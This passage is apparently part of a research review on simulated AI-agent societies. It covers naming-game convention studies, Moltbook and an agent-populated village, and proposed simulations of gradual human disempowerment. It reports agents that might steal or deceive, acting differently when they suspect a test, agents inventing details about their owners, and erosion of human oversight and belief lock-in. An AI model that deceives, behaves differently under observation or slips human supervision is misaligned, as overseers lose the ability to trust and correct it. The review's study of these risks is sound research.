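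Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents nevertheless favoured M.

The preference becomes visible after two interactions. The table pairs each history with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. A model that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns.

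| First two interactions | Chance of picking M next | Mirror image: chance of picking Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Picked M without a match, then Q without a match | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Picked Q without a match, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M, then picked M without a match | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The chance of picking M, averaged over these eight histories, is 56.3%. This slight preference comes from the model. Interaction turns it into a convention because, as M becomes more common, more agents have histories that lead them to pick it again.

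Testing only an agent's first choice will miss a preference that appears later in the game. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a later naming-game study with 16 agents on fixed networks, includes such a test. Over 2,000 prompts without memory, the models showed no clear preference among ten letters, but one might still have appeared once the agents had some history.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always picked the losing letter. Enough of these agents converted the whole population, but the share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any planted agents.

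### The dispute over data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents' agreement shows much less than it seems to. One objection is that after a successful match, the program limits an agent's options to the matched name, which makes further matches on that name likely whatever the model does. Törnberg also co-wrote the review of validation in 35 simulations.

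Their main objection is data leakage, meaning that the model was trained on the results it is supposed to produce. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. An agent would leave the same record whether it discovered a convention or acted out a known result.

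Barrie and Törnberg suggest that researchers could invent a game that is absent from models' training data, or examine a model's internals for signs that it recognises the game. They add that leakage affects people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When the team asked the models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, the models always answered that it was one person. A model with that belief should keep the first letter that works. If all the agents did so, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. But in the table above, Llama 3.1 kept its letter at most 16% of the time after a match followed by a failure.

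The reply is most convincing on collective bias. Narrowing an agent's options after a match treats every letter alike, so it can't explain a preference for one of them, and knowing that such games end in agreement gives a model no reason to prefer M to Q. Leakage also doesn't easily explain why different models favour different letters, or why a settled population switches to a minority's convention when the textbook advice is to keep one that works.

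The agents' agreement is weaker evidence, because the standard mathematical model of the naming game has no training data and converges in much the same way. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides a model's training data. They deliberately chose a game with no correct letter. In informal trials with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, most models' answers cited published research as the basis for their choices.

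### Predicting the group from one agent

Members of the same team later found a way to measure how much of the result comes from the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to pick each of two words after every possible history. A program then played the game from this record, without calling the model again, and closely matched the behaviour of actual language-model agents. For very large populations they could replace even the simulation with an equation:

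rate of change of x_k = sum over all i and j of [x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)] − x_k

Here x_k is the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. P reflects the model's habits, and the products of shares represent random meetings. The group's behaviour can therefore be explained, but it cannot be inferred from a single agent's first answer.

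Flint and colleagues found that interaction in groups of 24 agents could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Four models had almost the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

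Population size also affected the outcome. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the population grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100%. Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, so the model's slight preference always determines the result. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents before releasing thousands could therefore see a mixture of outcomes that the full population would never produce.

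All the agents in each population ran on the same model and met at random. Lee and colleagues consider the original naming-game populations too uniform and too simple to count as a society, though they mention only the version with two names, not the one with ten. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that such studies consistently find that populations agree on conventions and that the outcome depends on the underlying model.

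### Awareness in studies of AI agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues did not intend their agents as stand-ins for people, so what the model learned in training is part of the system under study rather than contamination. If a company's AI purchasing agent would recognise a coordination problem in a real market, agents in a simulated market should recognise it too. The PIMMUR pilot marked the naming-game paper down because its agents had no individual profiles, but they don't need profiles if they represent many copies of one product.

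The right instructions also depend on what the simulation is meant to study. A prompt that tells agents to maximise profit would spoil a study of whether people become greedy in markets, but it belongs in a simulation of trading agents if companies give theirs the same instruction.

Test awareness remains a problem because simulated agents may act differently if they suspect an experiment, and an agent handling a real order has little reason to suspect one. An agent that takes its surroundings for a game, as those in Emergence World may have done, might steal more readily than it would at work, while one that suspects a safety test might steal less. Researchers who can edit a model's internal workings could run the same simulated town or market twice, once with test awareness raised and once with it suppressed. If theft and deception were about equally common in both runs, test awareness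 would be an unlikely explanation for them. If the rates differed widely, researchers would need to measure how often agents at work suspect a test before treating either run as representative of them.

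## How simulated AI societies compare with deployed ones

A simulation whose agents represent AI systems should resemble populations of agents that people use. Before 2026, researchers had hardly any such population to compare it with. An earlier AI-only social network, Chirper.ai, had about 65,000 agents, but they ran on a preset choice of models. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. In June, residents of a temporary village in California spent four weeks with personal agents that dealt with one another on their behalf. Both provide a check on what simulations have suggested about agents' norms, conformity and self-government, although neither was a controlled experiment.

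### How Moltbook works

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that an owner installs on a computer. A file named SOUL.md describes the agent's personality. At regular intervals, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time.

Four studies examined the resulting records in detail. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to separate the agents' own behaviour from their owners' influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents changed through contact with others. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced behaviour to the platform's instructions, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked the language used in the platform's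 forums.

| Study | Period from launch | Agents | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | 14 days | 55,932 | 226,938 | 447,043 |
| Li, Li and Zhou | To 8 February | 38,830 who posted | 290,251 | 1.8 million |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 120,811 who posted | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 100 days | 179,062 | 3.1 million | 1.7 million |

None of these collections is complete. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) counts 11.7 million comments in the first three weeks. Findings about posts are therefore more reliable than findings about conversations. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of threads contain no reply to a comment, but their software missed some nested replies.

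### Whether the agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou first tested whether agents learned from votes. They split each agent's posts into blocks of ten and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each block. If an agent learned from votes, its next ten posts would be more like the popular ones. On average, the agents' posts didn't change in this way, and the results were much the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

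They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. They then asked agents, in 45 separate posts, to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of these requests got any comments. Agents named real accounts or posts in the comments on only one, and those agents didn't agree with each other.

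Moltbook's checklist may explain the lack of learning. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, it had no step for agents to check replies to their own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after Li, Li and Zhou's data end. Many agents may never have seen how their posts were doing. The before-and-after test also needs at least 40 posts from an agent in under two weeks, so it covers only the most prolific agents.

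Li, Han and colleagues found change over 100 days in the forums but not in the agents. Across 42 active forums, the average difference between two forums' vocabularies grew by about a third. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight. Agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not start writing more like one another.

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums became distinct by attracting and keeping agents that already fitted in. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum the newcomers chose and 0.34 to another, random forum. Agents whose posts fitted well also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

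The figures for newcomers have another possible explanation. A first post in a cybersecurity forum will resemble other posts about cybersecurity whoever writes it. The agent may also have read the forum just before posting and adapted within minutes. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* attributes much of what agents write to the text in their input at that moment, and *Got a Secret?* (2026) argues that seeing others' posts can influence an agent that has adopted no lasting norm. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift towards posts that win votes. The studies are more convincing in showing that agents don't change slowly and lastingly than in showing that they don't imitate each other.

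### How much came from people

Moltbook became famous within days for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete, but doubts soon followed. Ning Li recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

Ning Li used timing to estimate how often people intervened. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. The measure is

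coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Ning Li classified agents by how irregularly they posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

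Irregular timing, however, is weak evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the 100 most active agents, counting both posts and comments, and found irregular timing in 99 of them, though these agents were plainly automated. One acted 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. Moltbook also shortened its schedule from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period covered by Ning Li's data. An agent that posted exactly on schedule for two days before the change and five days after it would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced.

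Ning Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one fell in between and two could not be classified. But if 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include none that are autonomous about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The drop in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of posts before a security shutdown to 0.06% after it, is more suggestive. Owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, so Ning Li infers that people had been sustaining the theme. But the theme could also have faded on its own, and the reported dates conflict. The paper says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times it gives are 68 hours apart, and Li, Li and Zhou recorded 19,753 active agents on a day when the site was supposedly offline.

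Other evidence is independent of the timing of posts and the shutdown. Agents often wrote about "my human", which echoed Moltbook's instructions to consider sharing "something you helped your human with today". Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the early period, nearly all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another.

People clearly shaped much of the early spectacle, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Owners can also influence their agents without intervening. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents as resistant to social feedback but highly sensitive to edits to SOUL.md. If an owner writes in that file that the agent is a prophet and then leaves it alone, the agent will pass the timing test.

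### A village with 239 agents

The California experiment was far smaller, but its agents belonged to people who lived near one another and could act on what the agents arranged. It took place at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Cosmos Institute, 2026), by one of the organisers, reports that residents sent their 239 agents 4,866 messages, about 20 per agent. The early messages were mostly about practical matters such as where dinner was.

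The agents also arranged introductions. Residents told them 505 things they wanted, from a cofounder to a new home for a large dog. A matching service found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents negotiated over whether their owners should meet. They proposed 572 introductions, of which people accepted 147, or 26%. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes these as 147 meetings, but the organisers counted an introduction as accepted once the two people began chatting. For accepted introductions, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, and the median time from finding a match to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

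One resident built a forum where agents published 469 posts and worked on a charter for themselves. Huxiu reports that two apparently separate agents in a discussion there turned out to be posting from the same account. It also reports that another agent proposed packaging the forum's discussions to earn money from them, and that other agents objected over several rounds. Owners could direct their agents throughout, so the number of posts doesn't show how much of the charter the agents came up with themselves.

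Agents also helped allocate a community fund. Residents created 82 AI personas with stated values, and 35 proposals competed for $10,000. In each of ten rounds, the personas estimated how much good more money would do for each proposal, and a program combined the estimates to divide $1,000. The money went to items such as 3D-printer filament and a bucket hat. The residents never confirmed the final allocation. Nodes Digest, a newsletter, calls the allocations simulated and notes that no agent had the standing to carry out its recommendations.

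Some agents invented details about their owners. The agents together used up the credits that paid for all of them, and they suggested so many promising meetings that some residents couldn't keep up. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can cause problems for the community even when each one serves its owner well.

### Where simulations and the field agree

| Behaviour | In simulations | Among deployed agents |
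|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | Agents in the naming game settled on one name | Moltbook agents agreed on no leading users, and forums' vocabularies grew apart |
| Conformity | Agents often switched to their peers' answers | Moltbook agents showed no lasting shift towards popular posts |
| Disagreement | Smallville's characters were too agreeable | A classifier found conflict in 0.01% of the relations between Moltbook messages, but village agents argued over money |
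| Attention | A small elite drew most of the followers and reposts | The top 1% of Moltbook agents received 43.5% of upvotes |
| Self-government | Emergence World's agents passed laws | Village agents drafted a charter, while Moltbook agents rarely voted down harmful posts |

Simulated and deployed AI societies match most clearly in how unequally attention is distributed. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) and *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) also list this inequality among Moltbook's similarities to human networks. It is a weak test of a simulation, because almost any site that shows popular posts to more users will produce it. The agents' agreeableness is a more specific match. Moltbook posts received 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes, whereas downvotes make up 10–20% of all votes on Reddit. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful material received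 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Simulated and deployed societies differ most in how agents affect one another. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) contrasts the echo chambers and polarisation of large simulations with the shallow interaction on Moltbook. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that were unsure of an answer deferred to confident peers. This result is compatible with the Moltbook findings, because most conformity experiments show an agent its peers' answers and measure its next choice, while the Moltbook studies looked for changes that lasted over many posts.

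The naming game rewarded agents for matching each other's choices, but Moltbook did not, and its agents failed to agree on norms. That failure doesn't refute the game's result, but it is a reason not to expect conventions wherever many agents meet. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that researchers design simulations to bring out social behaviour, by giving agents goals and memory. For example, Huxiu reports that in Project Sid, the Minecraft simulation, 30 agents in one village took up 15 occupations, but their roles became unstable when researchers removed the part of the program that inferred other agents' goals.

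Besides the role of owners, missing information about the agents makes a fair comparison difficult. Only 1.5% of Moltbook agents name their language model in their profile, so researchers can't tell whether differences between Moltbook and a simulation come from the models. They also can't see most agents' instructions, and they disagree about whether the agents have lasting memory. Li, Li and Zhou list it as a feature of Moltbook, but both Li, Han and colleagues and Zerhoudi and colleagues believe the agents lack it.

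A platform's rules also affect how agents behave. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. Emergence World's agents could pass laws and Moltbook's could not, so a difference in self-government between the two may come entirely from the tools the agents had.

### What a proper test would require

Researchers who already know the field data can adjust a simulation until it matches, so they should record its predictions before the data come in. Edge Esmeralda (2026), published before the village opened, predicted that agents would form conventions within a week, though only in pockets of the village, and that residents with active agents would make more acquaintances than those with idle agents. Cosmos Institute's account reports totals and anecdotes but not the comparisons needed to test either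 prediction. Another prediction, that some agents would stay faithful to their owners' wishes and others wouldn't, would fit almost any result.

Predictions can be more exact. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, registered two quantitative predictions before testing them in small economies of Claude agents. Those economies were experimental, but researchers could do the same with a live platform:

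1. Owners who take part disclose their agents' models, instructions and memory, and software logs every human intervention. This replaces guesses from timing.
2. Researchers build a simulation with the same mix of agents and the same platform rules, and adjust it using only an early period of field data.
3. Before the platform changes a rule, they run the simulation many times and publish a predicted range for each outcome. They also publish the forecasts of simpler methods, such as assuming that nothing will change.
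4. The platform applies the new rule to half of its communities, chosen at random, so that news or a wave of new users affects both halves. Agents should stay within one half, or the rule's effects will spread to the other.
5. Researchers calculate the results for the simulation and the platform with the same code. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) already applies the same measures to Moltbook and Reddit.

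A second village could test the role of owners more directly. Cosmos Institute wants to compare activities led by people, those led by agents with human approval, and a mix of the two.

The difficulty of the test would depend on which outcomes the simulation had to predict. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority. The number of posts per day fell by 48%, a drop that anyone who had read the new instructions might have guessed. But the share of threads in which the original poster took part stayed at about 13% in the first four days of data after the change. A simulation that predicted the first result but missed the second would have added little to what a reader could guess from the instructions.

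## What a simulation could show about structural risk

When Moltbook changed its instructions, researchers could measure the effect within days. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, would take years or decades and happen only once. Nobody could check a simulation of the whole process against the outcome in time to act on what they learned. But the argument that gradual disempowerment will happen has many separate steps, and researchers can already test some of them.

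No one appears to have simulated the whole process with language-model agents. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest, but it uses equations instead. In its model, governments concentrate on visible crises, lose the staff who could plan ahead, and delegate more decisions to AI, which weakens them further. People's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. If people have formal ways to challenge AI decisions and high-impact problems get a guaranteed share of attention, this takes 25 to 35 years. Sahoo wrote the feedback into the equations, so the results are not evidence that it exists. They show only how fast the decline would be if the feedback were as strong as assumed.

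A simulation also needs a definition of disempowerment that some runs could fail to meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on AI is not enough. Researchers should therefore let simulated citizens try to take back control and record how often they succeed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A simulation could drop that assumption by including wars, recessions or bans that halt AI development for several years.

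Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into the economy, culture and the state. The table gives one way to test each part.

| Domain | What a simulation could test | What the modeller must assume | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Whether competition pushes firms to stop supervising AI | What AI can do, what it costs and how customers respond to lower prices | Firms that keep people in charge hold their market share |
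| Culture | Which ideas spread among AI agents | How much of culture AI carries and how far people trust it | Ideas that harm people die out even when AI does most of the spreading |
| State | Whether AI officials refuse harmful orders | Whether governments that don't need their citizens would neglect them | AI officials refuse as reliably as human ones, or citizens regain control |

### Jobs and firms

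The loss of human jobs depends mostly on economic assumptions. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as people. Cheaper AI displaced fewer workers because it led firms to expand. In the equal-cost case, no firm dismissed anyone, but unemployment rose because firms hired fewer people.

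How much firms expand depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose 100 people make 100 units of a product and AI halves the human work in each unit. If lower prices raise sales by 20%, the firm needs 60 people, but if sales double, it still needs 100. Fofanah found that customers' response determines how many workers AI displaces. A modeller has to estimate this response from data about real customers, and a language model playing the firm's manager can't supply it.

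*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) illustrates the same dependence on assumptions. In its model, labour's share of income declines slowly, much as it has in the past, when the rate of AI adoption is low, but collapses when the rate is eight times as high. If incomes exposed to AI fall by 10%, consumption in the model falls by 3.92 points, and the richest fifth of households account for 3.54 of them. That figure is their 59% share of consumption multiplied by their assumed exposure to AI of 0.60 and by the 10% fall.

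Language models can add workers' responses to a simulation. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a language model chooses whether each worker learns new skills, changes occupation, resists or leaves, and fixed rules then update jobs and wages. The simulated workers represent people, so researchers would have to compare their choices with those of real workers who face the same losses.

Researchers could test more directly whether competition drives out human supervision. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose to those that don't. A simulated market could include both kinds of firm and use real AI agents to do the work, as Yuan and colleagues did to measure errors for their study of insurance. Suppose a mistake costs $500, a human check costs $2 and the check catches 80% of mistakes. If the AI errs in 1% of tasks, each check saves $4 on average, which is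 more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.3%, each check saves only $1.20, and a firm that stops checking gains an advantage. Firms that keep oversight could therefore win in a simulation today but lose as AI improves, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each generation of models.

Income alone wouldn't settle the question either, because people might live well on shares or state benefits while AI systems made most economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision, and a simulation could record both. Share ownership would protect people only if property rights survived, which many economic models take for granted.

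### Ideas that spread through machines

Researchers can directly observe how ideas spread among AI agents in a simulation, because the agents are the AI systems they want to study. According to Kulveit and colleagues, ideas that badly harmed their followers have usually died out because they needed people to spread them. AI could weaken this check by spreading ideas itself. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, the conversations became part of later training data, and a few lines of instructions can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

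*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) provides a suitable set-up, in which agents in a network discuss a single statement and the program measures how strongly each agent believes it after every round. Researchers can change who tries to persuade the others, where that agent sits in the network and whether an opponent is present. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users choose an AI model and tell it what attitude to take, and less successful users tend to copy more successful ones. No single combination of model and attitude takes over permanently. But the study measures success by payoffs in a few games, and outside the laboratory an idea may spread because it is entertaining or because a company profits from it.

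To test the claim about harmful ideas, researchers could introduce an idea that makes its followers worse off and vary how much of its spread is due to AI agents. If the idea died out in every case, the claim would be weaker. If it survived only when AI agents did most of the spreading, the result would show that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of human culture will come to depend on AI.

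Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a related loop, in which an AI system learns beliefs from its users and then repeats them back. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, so they unknowingly count their own beliefs twice. Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. False beliefs become permanent when

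(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which each pass through the loop multiplies second-hand confidence. When it is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially and overwhelms the evidence that people gather for themselves, so chance errors in the first few rounds are never corrected. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21 and they settle on something false. A larger population doesn't necessarily cross the threshold, because people may give less weight to the opinion of a crowd than to that of a few friends.

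Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the agents' beliefs. On all four topics, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. Much of this convergence may come from the set-up, because the instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority, and the same small model generated both the agents' and the authority's responses. Since the agents received no new evidence about the topics, the simulation shows a loss of diversity but not lock-in, which would also require the agents to resist evidence against their shared view.

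Qiu and colleagues also checked for the effect in real users by analysing 837,989 ChatGPT conversations. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages and looked for sudden changes in trend when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three version changes. Over the whole year, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the team followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The team calls this early evidence and doesn't know why the drops occurred. Still, few simulations of any part of the disempowerment argument include this kind of check.

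### Rulers and officials

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI advice to government in Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne. Emperors kept the sole right to approve a draft decision or write a new one, but the officials who wrote the drafts gained much of the real power. A modern minister who approves whatever an AI system drafts could likewise keep formal authority but lose much of the real power.

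Language models would be poor stand-ins for ministers in a test of how carefully they check AI-written drafts, because the models tend to be too agreeable. Researchers could instead give real officials AI-written drafts with planted errors and measure how many they catch after weeks of good drafts. A simulation could then use the measured rate to estimate what happens when thousands of officials approve drafts from the same model.

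Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need, and they cite states that are funded by oil revenue and are less accountable to their people. The history of these states is better evidence than a simulation, because a language model playing a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers would mostly show how the model writes about rulers.

Another part of their argument suits simulation well. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, and AI systems that replaced them might always obey. Researchers could give AI agents the roles of officials, order them to harm citizens and record how often they refuse, including when the agents around them comply. If the agents refused as often as people do, this limit could survive automation. A government could still switch to a more obedient model, so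 the result would apply only to the models tested.

### When one loss causes another

A central claim of Kulveit and colleagues is that when people lose influence in one domain, this causes them to lose it in others, as when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying. Testing each domain separately would miss this effect. Remedies can also move the problem from one domain to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone, people keep their incomes but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

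The strength of the whole loop matters more than the strength of any one link. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, each point lost reduces their political influence by half a point, and each political point lost reduces their economic influence by a further 0.8 points. Each round of economic losses is then 0.4 times the previous one, so the total economic loss levels off at about 16.7 points. If the multiplier were above 1, the losses would grow until no influence was left. Researchers would have to estimate the strength of both links to know which case applies.

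*From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) connects two of the domains. Language-model households decide how much to work and spend and exchange opinions about the economy, while the firm and the government follow fixed rules. The economy can change public opinion, but angry households can't vote out the government and the firm can't lobby it. A simulation of disempowerment would need those connections, including the ones that might stop people from losing influence. If voters regularly responded to lost income by forcing the government to tax AI profits, and kept control of how it spent the money, that would count against the disempowerment argument.

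### Four kinds of result

A simulation that can't forecast the future may still show that something is possible or that one rule works better than another. Each kind of result needs different evidence.

| Kind of result | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | People lose influence although every AI does as it is told | The effect disappears without its supposed cause and survives changes of wording and model |
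| One rule works better than another | Requiring human approval slows the loss | Many paired runs, the same ranking under other plausible assumptions, and a field trial where possible |
| There is a tipping point | Beliefs lock in above a certain level of trust | Runs on both sides of the threshold, and a measurement of where the real society stands |
| A forecast | People will make a given share of decisions in 2040 | A record of correct predictions made in advance that beat simpler methods |

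Even a very artificial simulation can show that a mechanism is possible. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses small grids in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues separate goals. The researchers measure how much the assistant reduces the bystander's ability to act, without claiming that the grids resemble any real workplace. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), 25 simulated residents share a community with three factories, and the researchers change the residents' values to see whether the community fails. They set those values through the instructions, so it is essential to check whether rewording the instructions changes the result.

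Comparing rules requires more, since the better rule may depend on who lives under it. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents that elected a leader did better and lasted longer than groups without one. In another experiment, agents could join an institution that punished free riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents chose the one with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for reasoning mostly chose the one without it and exploited other agents. A regulator who tested only GPT-4o would have been too confident in voluntary enforcement.

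A tipping point is useful only if someone can measure how close society is to it. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives an exact threshold, but nobody knows the real values of the two weights. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a measure for one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

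Both terms use the person's original goals, so an adviser can't improve its score by changing what the person wants. The comparison with the person's original abilities is harder to maintain, because unused skills fade. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots and connects them to the gradual scenario. Data like this could show whether real users are moving in the direction a simulation predicts.

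Forecasts are the hardest claims to test. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt. If a simulation predicts disaster unless a government passes a new law, and the government passes it and no disaster follows, the forecast may have been correct or a false alarm. Researchers could build a track record on smaller predictions, such as the effects of a rule change on a live platform, but accuracy over a few weeks would be weak evidence for a forecast about 2040.

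### Cascades and rare extremes

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on research into systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and power grids. These systems often contain feedback loops. Programs that predict house prices, for instance, can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then enter the next predictions. Failures can also cascade, as when a power cut disables internet equipment and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. AI systems may be especially vulnerable because one faulty model can serve thousands of applications.

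A few runs can easily miss the worst outcomes. If a disastrous cascade occurs in 1% of simulated histories, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Researchers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should also vary how closely the systems are connected, since Kolt and colleagues expect faults in isolated AI systems to do less damage.

Kolt and colleagues recommend that governments act early with measures that can work on a large scale, write rules that adapt to new information, and set thresholds for intervention that allow for rare disasters. They warn that waiting for better evidence can make action useless, just as closing a border does little once a disease has spread. A simulation can help even if it can't forecast accurately, by showing which early measures work in many simulated histories and which warning signs appear before a cascade.

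*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) catalogues failures for researchers to look for. It distinguishes sudden disasters, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as growing polarisation. In one of its two scenarios, AI agents trade power on an electricity grid. The agents might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, cause chaotic price swings or develop their own ways of communicating. In the other, AI agents in a welfare system come to score citizens although nobody designed a scoring system.

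The catalogue is based on scenarios and earlier literature, so it doesn't show how likely any of these failures is. But several of them would be much easier to simulate than gradual disempowerment. An electricity market, for example, has known rules and produces prices every day, and researchers could simulate it with the same trading agents that companies plan to deploy.

### From short experiments to long histories

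A sudden takeover by one system would make most of this work irrelevant. Even without one, those who favour multi-agent experiments acknowledge several obstacles.

Because of the cost of computing, researchers can try only a few of the possible ways to introduce AI into a society and must guess about the rest. Advocates reply that researchers can concentrate on the most informative cases, and that developers are making models cheaper to run. But cheaper models will also put more and faster agents into the real world, so the society that researchers need to simulate will grow along with the simulations. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, 2025) takes a shortcut to reach millions of agents, using language-model "archetypes" to represent groups of similar agents. Like the small networks that Guan and colleagues used, these archetypes may leave out the unusual agents that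 start a cascade.

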